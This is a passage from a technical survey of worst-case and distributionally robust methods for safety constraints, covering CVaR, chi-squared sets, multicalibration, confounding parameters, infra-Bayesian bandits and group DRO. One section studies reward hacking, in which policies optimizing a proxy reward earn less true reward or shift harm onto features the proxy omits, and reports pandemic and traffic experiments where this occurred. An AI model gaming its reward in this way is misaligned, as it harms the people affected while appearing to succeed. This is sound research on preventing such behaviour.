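Suppose the city can predict the mean exposure in each district under each plan and check it with sensors. If the districts are the only groups that matter, the city can then protect them without giving anything up, because Plan A gives a mean of 9 in both and the city can allow up to 15 in each. But district means alone don't protect every tenth of the residents. The mean in each district would still be 9 if a tenth of its residents had an exposure of 90 and the rest had none.

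The city also needs a limit on variation within a district. If nobody breathes more than 1.2 times the district mean, the worst-off tenth under Plan A averages at most 10.8, and the city can allow district means up to 12.5. Without sensors the cap was 1.5, and with a reading for every resident it could be 15 for a plan that exposes everyone equally. The district measurements therefore close about four fifths of the gap between those two caps.

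The factor of 1.2 is an assumption, like the 1.6 ratio that failed once an optimizer had a reason to concentrate pollution. It is more credible over a small area because air mixes over short distances, and a planner has little control over the mixing. A district with 90% of the residents is probably too large for this argument to hold, so the city would need many small zones.

More generally, if the limit is h and the city measures only the population mean, the cap on that mean is αh. If it measures zones where nobody exceeds k times the zone's mean, the cap is h/k. Better resolution helps whenever k is below 1/α, and most when the groups to protect are small. For groups of 1%, the cap from the mean alone would be only 0.15. The city should buy sensors if the extra output under the higher cap is worth more than they cost. A wider set is the fallback when nobody can measure the missing quantity,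 or when the victims don't live in one place. If people with asthma live in every district, air sensors won't show that the same exposure harms them more.

### Sets defined by distance from the data

Hashimoto and colleagues used a different set, which contains every distribution within a certain distance of the observed one. They measured distance by the *chi-squared divergence*:

D(Q, P) = E_P[(L − 1)²]

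Here L is the factor by which Q raises or lowers each person's weight. They proved that for a minority group with share α of the population, the highest average loss over all distributions within a radius of (1/α − 1)² is at least the group's own average loss. For a group that makes up a tenth of the population, that radius is 81, which is larger than necessary. When Q is the group's own distribution, L is at most 1/α and averages 1 across the population, so the divergence is at most 1/α − 1, or 9 for this group.

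A general formula from Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, gives the worst average over a set of radius r:

the minimum over η of η + √(1 + r) × √(E_P[(X − η)₊²])

Hashimoto and colleagues print the constant as √(1 + 2r), which matches a divergence defined with an extra factor of ½. Under their own definition, it gives a valid but looser bound.

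The squared term makes this set more sensitive than CVaR to a few very large harms. For example, a plan might expose 1% of residents to 50 and everyone else to 5.

| Set of distributions | Worst average exposure |
|---|---|
| The population only | 5.45 |
| Every group of at least 10% | 9.5 |
| Chi-squared radius 9 | 18.9 |
| Chi-squared radius 81 | 45.7 |

With a limit of 15, the plan passes the CVaR constraint and fails both chi-squared constraints. The chi-squared set of radius 9 contains a distribution in which the exposed 1% make up 31% of the population, a larger share than they could make up of any real group containing at least a tenth of the population. Whether this is too cautious depends on whether the city wants to protect groups smaller than a tenth. If it does, it could do so more directly by choosing a smaller α.

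Duchi and Namkoong studied a family of divergences in which CVaR is a limiting case. They leave the choice of divergence and radius to developers, and suggest splitting the data into deliberately dissimilar parts to see which choice does well on all of them. They also proved that wider protection can require more data. For the chi-squared set, the error from a finite sample shrinks roughly as the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as much data. For a wider set in the same family, the error can shrink as the fifth root, so halving it takes 32 times as much.

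A very large harm in the data may be an error, since a broken sensor that reads 5,000 looks just like a badly polluted street. Hashimoto and colleagues called it an open question whether one method could both protect unknown groups and resist outliers. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) combines the two aims for models that predict the time until an event. The method sets aside a small share ε of the data with the highest losses and applies a weighted form of CVaR to the rest. If it were used as a safety constraint with ε at 2%, an optimizer could harm 2% of the residents without limit, because the verifier would treat their readings as errors.

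### Bad luck that looks like a group

When harm is partly a matter of chance, the worst-off tenth may not be a group in any useful sense. Suppose a plan gives every resident the same 10% risk of an asthma attack. Afterwards, about a tenth of the residents have had an attack, and they count as a subpopulation with an attack rate of 100% under a constraint that allows any group.

Duchi and colleagues avoid this by averaging over chance first. They compute the expected harm for people with the same recorded features, such as age and address, and then take the CVaR of those expected values. In the asthma example, the result is 10%. The set is smaller because it allows only the mix of recorded features to change, so it misses differences among people whose records are identical. They give the example of predicting reoffending from the type of crime, when unmeasured income or location also matters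 and differs between racial groups. They extend the method to such cases, but the bound loosens as the effect of the unmeasured variables on harm grows.

Expected harm is also hard to estimate when each person appears in the data only once. In one version of their guarantee with nine recorded features, the error shrinks as the tenth root of the sample size, so halving the error would take 1,024 times as much data. Their experiments went much better than this, and they suspect the guarantee is too pessimistic.

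The problem is worse for harms that a person either suffers or doesn't. The mean m then fixes the whole distribution, because a share m of people suffers the harm. CVaR at level α is m/α, up to a maximum of 1, just as when the verifier knew only the mean. Requiring CVaR at the 10% level to be at most 50% is therefore the same as requiring the mean to be at most 5%. The constraint can't distinguish a plan that gives everyone a 5% risk of illness from one that is certain to make half of the small district ill.

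Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved a general version of this for classifiers, where the yes-or-no harm is an error. For a broad family of divergence-based sets, the worst-case error rate increases with the ordinary error rate until the worst-case rate reaches 100%. Minimizing the worst-case error rate therefore favors the same classifier as minimizing the ordinary error rate, which is already the aim of ordinary training.

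Training classifiers on a smooth substitute for the number of errors, as developers do in practice, doesn't solve the problem. Hu and colleagues proved that a solution of robust training for a two-class problem is also a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss, meaning one that penalizes large mistakes more heavily. The steeper loss makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers but doesn't generally make it robust to a changed population. When a model predicts a continuous quantity, however, the loss that matters after deployment can be the same as the training loss, so the result doesn't undermine the CVaR constraint on exposure, which did distinguish Plan A from Plan B.

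They trace the failure to a set that is too flexible, since the imagined adversary can choose a separate weight for every data point. Their remedy is to have the user sort the data into groups and allow only one weight per group. For a chi-squared set of moderate radius δ, the worst-case risk becomes

the average risk + √δ × the standard deviation of risk across groups

In the illness example, a uniform 5% risk does not vary between districts, so the worst case stays at 5%. When half of the small district becomes ill, the standard deviation is 15 percentage points, and with δ at 1 the worst case is 20%. On a letter-recognition dataset, the method cut the worst-case error over the chosen groups from 36.6% to 22.5%, but the average error rose from 14.3% to 19.3%. The version without groups had a worst-case error of 34.7%.

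This remedy again requires naming groups, which is often hard. *MCGrad* (2025), which describes a tool for finding miscalibrated groups automatically, notes that many machine learning engineers struggle to define the relevant protected groups by hand.

### Every group that a simple rule can pick out

*Multicalibration* is a compromise between protecting a few named groups and protecting every conceivable one. A predictor is calibrated on a group if, among members who receive a prediction of v, the average outcome is close to v. But a predictor can be calibrated on a group and still be wrong about part of it. For example, a predictor of illness could give everyone in a small district the district's average risk, which is correct for the district as a whole but far too low for the streets beside a factory.

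*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) closes the loophole by requiring the predictor to be calibrated, within an error ε, on every sufficiently large group in a class C. The class might contain every group defined by a combination of four recorded attributes, or every group a small decision tree can pick out. These groups may overlap, and nobody has to list them one by one.

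Multicalibration concerns the accuracy of predictions, so it doesn't limit harm by itself. But it keeps each group's average harm within about ε of the group's average prediction, so a verifier can keep average harm below h in every group by keeping the average prediction below h − ε. People harmed by chance don't weaken this guarantee, since no rule can pick them out in advance. But the guarantee doesn't protect a group whose members can't be identified from recorded attributes.

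The learning algorithm finds a group and a predicted value for which the average outcome differs from the prediction, corrects those predictions, and repeats. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that it can start from any predictor without making that predictor less accurate overall, an advantage over CVaR constraints, which usually reduce average performance somewhat. Finding the miscalibrated group is the difficult step. They proved that for a given class of groups this is as hard as weak agnostic learning, which is finding a rule that does slightly better than chance on noisy labels.

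*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that the number of samples needed for multicalibration grows as 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε² for plain calibration. At an error of ε = 0.01, that means a million samples instead of ten thousand, ignoring constants and logarithms. The higher rate applies even when the number of groups grows very slowly as ε shrinks, but 1/ε² is enough for a fixed list of groups. For data that arrive one at a time, *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the total error over T rounds must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3), even with only three disjoint groups, if group membership can depend on the predictions. An average error of 0.01 then takes about a million rounds.

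A safety constraint may need to account for tail harms within each group as well as averages. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, studied predictors that report a quantile together with CVaR, since CVaR depends on where the tail begins. The required sample size for these predictors grows as 1/ε⁴, which is a hundred million when the precision ε is 0.01.

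If the records omit group membership, a developer can predict it from other attributes. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) derives worst-case bounds for the true groups from the errors of these proxies. In a test that predicted the incomes of working adults in California without data on race, the bound certified an initial model as multicalibrated within about 0.21. This guarantee covers unrecorded groups but is too loose for a limit of a few percent.

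*Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) includes a theorem that extends the guarantee to a population with a different mix of recorded features, assuming that people with the same features still have the same distribution of outcomes. An optimizer can easily break this assumption. If a new plan puts a factory on a street, the residents' risk changes but their recorded features do not, so the old predictions are wrong.

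### Hidden causes and the parameter Γ

Hidden causes can also distort the records from which a planner learns what an action does. Suppose earlier planners considered 200 similar sites for a new type of factory and built on 100 of them. Exposure is 5 near the 50 windy sites they used and 20 near the 50 calm ones, but the records don't include wind. If the planners ignored wind, the other 100 sites have the same mix, and building everywhere would give an average exposure of 12.5. If they favored windy sites, more than half of the unused sites are calm, and the average would be higher.

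Statisticians call such a variable an *unobserved confounder*, because it affects both the past decision and the outcome. A *sensitivity model* limits how strongly it may have affected the decision. Let e(x) be the probability of the past decision given the recorded features x, and let e(x, y) be the probability given the outcome y as well. In Tan's marginal sensitivity model, as Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, present it, the odds may differ by at most a factor Γ:

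1/Γ ≤ [e(x, y) / (1 − e(x, y))] ÷ [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Γ

When Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. The recorded odds of building were even for the 200 sites, so a Γ of 2 means the true odds at any site were between 1:2 and 2:1.

| Γ | Most unused sites that could be still | Highest average exposure if the city builds everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 of 100 | 12.5 |
| 1.5 | 67 | 13.8 |
| 2 | 75 | 14.4 |
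| 3 | 83 | 15 |
| No limit | 100 | 16.3 |

With a limit of 15, the city can build everywhere if it is confident that Γ is at most 3.

Rosenbaum's older model also has a parameter called Γ, but defines it by comparing two cases with the same recorded features. In the row where Tan's Γ is 2, planners used 50 of 75 windy sites, for odds of 2:1, and 50 of 125 still sites, for odds of 2:3. Rosenbaum's Γ for the same history is 3, so a value calibrated for one model can't be used directly in the other.

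The records can't determine Γ, because every row of the table is consistent with the same data, 50 sites at 5 and 50 at 20. Records from thousands of similar sites would reduce random error but still not show what would have happened where nobody built. Instead of widening the uncertainty set, the city could get more information by measuring wind or by choosing some new sites at random.

Kallus and Zhou choose a policy by comparing it with a baseline, usually current practice. For each candidate policy, the algorithm finds the hidden confounding within the limit Γ that makes the policy look worst relative to the baseline. To do this quickly, it sorts past cases by how much they count against the policy, then gives the highest allowed weights to the cases above a cutoff and the lowest to the rest. It then adjusts the policy to do better against those weights and repeats. Because the weights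 are rescaled afterwards, the bound can be a little looser than in the table. At Γ = 2, for example, it would be 15 instead of 14.4.

If the baseline is among the candidates, the chosen policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from a sampling error that shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. This guarantee requires containment, which here means that the true odds lie within Γ. The set describes how people made past decisions, so a new policy can't push the truth outside it the way Plan B did with the 1.6 ratio. But the method assumes that each case's outcome depends only on its own treatment. Smoke that drifts from one factory to other sites violates that assumption, so the village could still be harmed.

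Kallus and Zhou tested the method on hormone replacement therapy, which the Women's Health Initiative examined in both an observational study and a randomized trial. The observational study suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%, but researchers stopped the hormone therapy part of the trial early because heart disease had increased. A common explanation is that women who chose the therapy had healthier habits, which the data didn't record.

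Kallus and Zhou learned treatment policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 in the trial. The outcome was blood pressure plus an artificial benefit of treatment, whose size they varied. When the benefit was moderate, methods that ignored hidden confounding did worse than treating nobody, while the robust policy did better than treating nobody for some values of Γ. When the benefit was large, the robust policy withheld too much treatment and did worse than the methods that ignored confounding.

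To choose Γ, they suggest removing each recorded variable in turn and measuring how much the odds of treatment change. In the hormone data, the odds mostly changed by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, except when the removed variable was highly predictive, such as age. If no hidden cause is as informative as age, a Γ of about 1.2 may be enough. A policy trained with Γ at 1.05 could do considerable harm if the true value was between 1.1 and 1.2, while one trained at 1.14 stayed safe up to 1.2. Someone still has to judge that the hidden variable is no stronger than the recorded ones. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) develops a newer method of this kind and also leaves the parameter to policymakers' prior beliefs.

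Even a very large Γ can't account for outcomes outside the range of the observed ones. *Distributionally Robust Causal Inference with Observational Data* (2022) shows that Tan's model is a special case of a distributionally robust problem, in which the unseen outcomes follow a reweighted version of the observed distribution. If an unused site lies in a valley that traps smoke and would produce an exposure of 60, no value of Γ represents that danger, because reweighting observed exposures of 5 and 20 can't produce 60.

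Long plans raise a different problem because the factors multiply if a hidden cause may affect every decision. Ten factors of 1.5 give about 58. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes bounds for sequences of decisions that grow exponentially with the number of steps. In applications to sepsis care and to a trial for autistic children, these bounds stopped being informative at a Γ of around 1.5. When only one chosen decision could be confounded, the bounds supported conclusions up to a Γ above five.

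Planning for hidden causes can lead to more intervention. In *Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability* (2026), the policies with the best worst case gave more people access to a program as the allowed confounding increased. The data allowed more hidden differences among people who had not received access, so the worst case for denying everyone access fell faster than the worst case for granting it. Kallus and Zhou's method instead returns to its baseline as Γ grows. A city using it has to decide whether the baseline is to build nothing or to keep running its existing factories, because that choice determines what counts as safe.

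## Controlled experiments on agents and classifiers

An experimenter who builds the environment knows its true risks. The experimenter can therefore measure how much uncertainty sets help a system that learns from experience and how much reward the system gives up by using them, which theorems about the sets don't measure.

### An agent that may be facing a trap

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, implemented an agent whose beliefs are infradistributions, for problems with no states and finitely many outcomes. They first checked that it reduces to an ordinary Bayesian agent when its set contains a single belief. The two agents' results were identical on four two-armed bandits.

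The main experiment adds a trap to a two-armed bandit. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the arm that pays more often also has a small chance of yielding −1,000 on each pull. All the agents start with even odds on which arm pays more often. The Bayesian agents also assign a probability to the world being risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent treats whether it is risky as Knightian uncertainty and plans for the worse case.

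| Risky worlds | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

A greedy agent always picks the arm with the highest expected reward. Aryal and colleagues also tried Thompson sampling, which explores more by acting on a hypothesis drawn at random from the agent's beliefs. With the wrong prior, Thompson sampling still had a catastrophe rate of 64.5%, so the extra exploration barely helped.

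The regret figures imply runs of 100 steps and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. That arm is then worth 0.7 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.3 per pull, which is 9.6 less than the other arm. The agent guesses on its first pull. If it gets a reward, it has probably found the higher-reward arm, which in a risky world is the trapped arm. The infra-Bayesian agent's worst case is always the risky world, so it switches to the arm that seems to give less reward. Its median regret of 9.6 corresponds to a single pull of the trapped arm.

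The Bayesian agent with a 1% prior values the better-paying arm at 0.7 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.6. The other arm is worth 0.3, so the agent keeps pulling the better-paying arm, which is the trap, until a catastrophe reveals what kind of world it is in. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 pulls is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, close to the observed rate.

By the same arithmetic, the two arms are equally attractive when the prior for a risky world is 4%. A Bayesian agent with a 50% prior would therefore also have avoided the trap, even though the true figure was 99%. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage is that nobody has to choose a prior, but this matters only if the chosen prior would have been wrong and very low.

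In a safe world, pulling the cautious arm loses 0.4 points per step, or 40 over a run. The infra-Bayesian agent can't learn that its caution is unnecessary, because the arm it pulls behaves the same way in safe and risky worlds. When only 1% of worlds are risky, a greedy Bayesian agent loses on average about 0.01 × 0.63 × 1,000, or 6 points per run, to traps. In expected reward, the infra-Bayesian agent gives up 40 points to avoid losing 6. Someone who considers a catastrophe much worse than −1,000 might still prefer that trade. The Bayesian agent's regret is only 4.8 even at the 95th percentile, so the regret figures don't show the 1.5% of runs that ended badly.

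A second bandit shows the same inflexibility more clearly. One arm's chance of reward lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other's between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism picks new values at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees at least a 0.4 chance of reward, and would keep doing so even if the first arm gave more reward for a thousand rounds. This is sensible if an adversary sets the values but wasteful otherwise. Aryal and colleagues compared the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents that were certain of one extreme combination of values, and acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pull the second arm.

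The main limitation for harm relocation is that every agent's hypotheses included the trap. The experiment tests what happens when a danger the designer has thought of gets the wrong probability. If the designer had left the trap out of both families of worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent would have pulled the better-paying arm like the others. Aryal and colleagues call their agent a proof of concept and list large hypothesis classes and continuous states as open problems.

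### Training against every reward that fits a proxy

A designer who can't identify the danger may still know something about how good the available measure is. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assume that a proxy reward and the hidden true reward have a correlation of r over the situations and actions that occur under a reference policy, an existing and tolerable way of acting. This assumption comes from Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, who define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and earning less true reward than the reference policy does.

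The uncertainty set contains every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy. If all rewards are scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, each member of the set has the form

R = r × P + √(1 − r²) × U

where P is the proxy and U is any quantity, scaled the same way, that is uncorrelated with P under the reference policy. U stands for whatever the proxy fails to record. Training then looks for the policy that does best against the worst possible U.

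This worst case has a simple formula. Let L be the factor by which a new policy makes each combination of situation and action more or less frequent than it was under the reference policy, and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence, the average of (L − 1)² under the reference policy. An adversary does the most damage by making U low wherever the new policy has increased its visits. If E[P] is the average proxy reward under the new policy, the guaranteed true reward is

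r × E[P] − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − E[P]²)

Subtracting E[P]² removes the part of the behavior change that lies along the proxy. U can't penalize that part because U is uncorrelated with the proxy.

Suppose r is 0.4 and a policy raises the proxy by 3 standard deviations. The smallest possible χ² for that gain is 9, at which the guaranteed true reward is 1.2. The guarantee falls to about 0.28 if χ² is 10 and to −2.5 if it is 25. The formula favors policies that improve the proxy while changing little else.

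Laidlaw and colleagues had already proposed a similar objective, called occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO). In the same units, ORPO maximizes

E[P] − √(1 − r²) × √χ²

Dividing the max-min formula by r makes it comparable to ORPO's. The max-min penalty then has a weight of √(1 − r²)/r, which is about 10 when r is 0.1, while ORPO's weight is about 1. When r is 0.9, the weights are 0.48 for max-min and 0.44 for ORPO. The methods therefore differ most when r is low, meaning the proxy is poor.

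Liu and colleagues compared them on five tasks in which the proxy leaves something out or measures the wrong thing:

- In the traffic task, self-driving cars merge onto a highway, and the proxy counts their speed where the true reward counts commuting time.
- In the pandemic task, a government chooses lockdown levels, and the proxy omits the political cost.
- In the glucose task, a controller doses insulin for a simulated patient, and the proxy measures cost instead of health risk.
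- In the tomato task, an agent waters plants on a grid, and the proxy adds a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler.
- In the language-model task, the proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters serves as the truth.

The table gives each policy's true reward and its worst-case reward over the set, both scaled so that the reference policy scores 0.

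| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Max-min training had the better worst case in all five tasks, but it was trained to maximize that quantity. ORPO earned more true reward in three of them, though it had some advantage because its developers chose its settings by looking at the true reward, which wouldn't be possible in practice.

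The pandemic task is the one case of actual reward hacking, since ORPO did worse there than the reference policy. Max-min avoided this, but its uncertainty set may not be the reason. ORPO needs a neural network to estimate L, and the original version trained that network only briefly. When Liu and colleagues trained it for longer and changed nothing else, ORPO's true reward in the pandemic task rose from −1.0 to 1.2, nearly the same as max-min's. The improved ORPO also had a slightly better worst case than max-min in the tomato task.

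The worst-case column also shows that every max-min policy in the table has a guaranteed reward below 0. A policy that copied the reference policy would do better, because its E[P] and χ² would both be 0, giving a guaranteed reward of 0. Under the theorem behind the method, the true reward improves by at least the guaranteed amount, so when that amount is negative, the policy could be worse than the reference. The actual improvements in the table are real, but the theorem doesn't explain them. A perfect optimizer of this objective would never finish below 0, so the negative values result from imperfect training.

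### Choosing the correlation

The results also depend heavily on r. Liu and colleagues trained a max-min policy for each of nine values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9. In the traffic task, where the reference policy's unscaled true reward is −1,004, the max-min policy reached −750 with r at 0.3 and −733 with r at 0.4, but it did worse than the reference policy at the other seven values. Across the four tasks other than the language-model task, max-min policies did worse than the reference policy in 23 of 36 runs.

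Small values of r make the set so wide that the policy is trained against absurd rewards, while large values make training rely too much on the proxy. ORPO beat the reference policy at seven of the nine matching settings in the traffic task but at none in the tomato task, where its unscaled true reward stayed below 1, compared with about 6 for the reference policy. Those settings covered only a narrow range of penalty strengths, and Liu and colleagues note that ORPO would need a wider search in practice.

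Liu and colleagues picked r by comparing worst-case scores, which doesn't require the true reward, and in all four tasks the resulting policy beat the reference policy. They suggest starting with a moderate value if nothing is known about r. A developer who can score even a sample of the reference policy's behavior by the true standard can do better by estimating r directly, with a confidence interval, instead of guessing how wide the set should be.

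In the language-model task, the reference policy was a fine-tuned model with 1.4 billion parameters and an unscaled true reward of 15.97. Max-min training raised this to 16.32, ORPO to 16.51, and averaging five small reward models, a common precaution against reward hacking, to 16.12. These differences are small, and the true reward comes from another model, which may make some of the same errors as the small reward model.

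### A cost that the proxy leaves out

Max-min training can be very cautious because U may be anything. Liu and colleagues therefore tested a narrower version, which assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown, nonnegative weights. During training, the known features were those in the proxy, which for the pandemic were infections, lockdown severity and the smoothness of policy changes.

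They then scored the finished policies in two ways. The first score is the worst case over all weightings of the proxy's features that have the right correlation with the proxy. The second uses the features of the true reward, some of which training did not include. In the traffic task, commuting time replaces speed, and in the pandemic task, political cost is added.

| Worst case over weightings of | Traffic, general max-min | Traffic, known features | Pandemic, general max-min | Pandemic, known features |
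|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy's features | −0.06 | 0.20 | −1.11 | 0.65 |
| The true reward's features | −0.06 | −0.12 | −1.11 | −0.17 |

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to harm relocation. In both tasks, the known-features version's policy was guaranteed to beat the reference policy under any admissible weighting. That guarantee disappeared once the scoring included a feature that the set had left out. In the pandemic task, the worst-case weighting put by far the most weight on political cost, which the policy had been free to change without penalty.

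The general version's scores didn't change. Although it had no variable for political cost, its uncertainty set already contained rewards that depend on anything, including political cost, so the training discouraged every large departure from the reference policy's behavior. In the pandemic task, its policy left the political feature at an average of exactly zero, so no weight on that feature could lower its score.

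The narrower set still did well in other respects. Even after its score fell in the pandemic task, the known-features policy scored better than the general one (−0.17 against −1.11) and earned more true reward, with political cost included (3.7 against 1.3). In the traffic task it earned more true reward (16.5 against 12.7), although its second worst-case score was slightly lower. A list of features that is mostly right can therefore be worth more than protection against everything, but the developer loses the assurance that nothing outside the list has become worse.

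The test is mild, though, because each task changed only one feature, which was part of an existing benchmark. Nobody searched for the omitted variable that would make the general policy perform worst.

### Behavior that the reference policy never shows

The general version also has a gap, because it defines the correlation between proxy and true reward only over what the reference policy does. If a new policy does something the reference policy never does, the assumption places no limit on how harmful this might be.

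In theory the formula handles such cases, because L, and therefore the penalty, is infinite for new behavior. But the network that estimates L learns from samples and can miss rare events. In the traffic task, ORPO's policy spent about 0.04% of its time in combinations of situation and action that the network classified as never visited by the reference policy. Training the network longer halved this share, and both max-min versions reduced it to zero. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the network flagged no new behavior under any policy. Liu and colleagues suspect that it may have been unable to detect any.

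The true worst-case score for any policy that does something new would be minus infinity, so all such policies would look equally bad. Liu and colleagues therefore excluded trajectories with new behavior from the worst-case scores and reported their frequency separately. This exclusion affects the ranking in the tomato task, where the max-min policy scored −1.37 and spent about 0.001% of its time on new behavior, while the improved ORPO scored −1.09 and spent about 0.003%. Max-min is safer only if the reward for new behavior could be as low as about −13,500.

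The exclusion matters for relocation because the harm an optimizer finds outside the set is likely to involve new behavior. Plan C would be an example if no earlier planner in the two-district city had used tall chimneys. An accurate estimate of L would rule out the plan and so protect the village, even though no variable records the village's air, but it would also rule out every harmless innovation. The approach resembles holding all omitted attributes at their starting values, except that it holds behavior near its starting point and doesn't need a list of the attributes.

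Better estimates of L also lengthen training, from 7 hours to about 37 in the glucose task and from 5 to about 10 in the traffic task.

### Training for the worst-off group

Most experiments with worst-case constraints over subpopulations involve classifiers and other predictors. In early work on users who leave a service that works badly for them, Hashimoto and colleagues ran two such tests, both using their chi-squared set and no group labels.

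In a simulation, two groups of equal size used a classifier that was retrained on whoever remained. One group's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs under ordinary training, but stayed at about 80% under robust training. Even when one group made up only 1% of users, its accuracy was about 75%.

In the second test, Hashimoto and colleagues trained autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, mixed in different proportions. They asked 1,000 participants to retype tweets in one of the dialects using one of the systems, then to rate it and say whether they would keep using it. They used the answers to simulate how the user base would change over time. Robust training raised the African-American English group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would stay from 0.7 to 0.85, with a slight loss for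 the Standard American English group.

The training constrained the model's loss, not participants' satisfaction. Participants' comments suggested that they valued completions of slang more than completions of common words, so part of the gain may come from a lucky mismatch between satisfaction and loss. Participants also represented a dialect group only by typing its tweets. Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the worst-off people it finds may not be from the groups known to suffer discrimination.

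In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) gave the training procedure each example's group label. They used three datasets in which a cue usually points to the right answer but sometimes misleads. In Waterbirds, which they built, 95% of the water birds appear against water and 95% of the land birds against land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognize blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are more common in contradictions.

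Each combination of answer and cue forms a group, and training minimizes the highest average loss of any group. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, increases the weights of groups with high losses, and updates the network more strongly on examples from those groups. Training this way takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

| Dataset | Average accuracy, ordinary | Average accuracy, worst-group | Lowest group accuracy, ordinary | Lowest group accuracy, worst-group |
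|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

Average accuracy falls by 1 to 4 percentage points, while accuracy on the worst-off group rises by 11 to 41. The trade is favorable because the neglected groups are tiny. Blond men make up 0.9% of the CelebA training images, so a classifier that got every one of them wrong would lose less than a point of average accuracy. Plan B could likewise pollute the small district with little effect on the average.

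### Constraints that hold only in training

Worst-group training did not produce these results with standard settings. Its lowest group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1%, the same as ordinary training. The networks were large enough to memorize the training images and classified essentially all of them correctly, including the rarest group, so the worst-case constraint was already satisfied and had no further effect on training. The networks did poorly on new images of blond men because they had memorized the few in the training data without learning to recognize others.

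Sagawa and colleagues solved this by preventing the network from memorizing, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by stopping training early. With the penalty, the lowest group accuracy on CelebA rose to 86.7%. Under ordinary training, the same penalty hurt the smallest groups. On Waterbirds, average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 95.7%, but the lowest group accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3%. A network that can't fit every example has to make errors somewhere, and errors confined to the smallest group raise the average loss least.

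The uncertainty set failed the guarantee's containment condition because it contained the groups only as they appeared in the sample, and 56 pictures of water birds on land are weak evidence about water birds on land in general. Sagawa and colleagues added a margin to each group's loss, proportional to one over the square root of the group's size, so that training would treat small groups' losses as higher than measured. On Waterbirds, this raised the lowest group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy by about 3 points.

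A simpler remedy is to show the network every group equally often. Equal sampling came close to worst-group training on two datasets, but on MultiNLI its lowest group accuracy was 64.8%, below that of ordinary training. Such fixed weights can overcorrect because some groups are easier to learn than others, while worst-group training adjusts its weights as the losses change.

Sagawa and colleagues also tested something close to an unrecorded variable by hiding gender from the CelebA training procedure. They replaced it with a label for wearing lipstick and four labels with no special connection to the problem, such as smiling, which made 64 groups in all. The lowest accuracy among the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the right groups and 37.8% for ordinary training. Lipstick worked as a substitute because it is a good predictor of gender in these photographs.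 An uncertainty set defined by recorded variables can therefore protect groups defined by an unrecorded one if the variables are closely related, but this test gives no reason to expect protection when they aren't.

### Newer methods without group labels

The benchmark results have held up. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a newer method, lists a lowest group accuracy of 89.9% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA for worst-group training, close to the original figures. Among the methods it lists that need fewer labels, DISC uses none and reaches 88.7% on Waterbirds. On MetaShift, another image dataset, DISC reaches 73.5%, slightly above the 72.8% of DFR, which does use labels. Other methods do less well, such as LfF, which uses labels only to check its results and reaches 78.0% on Waterbirds.

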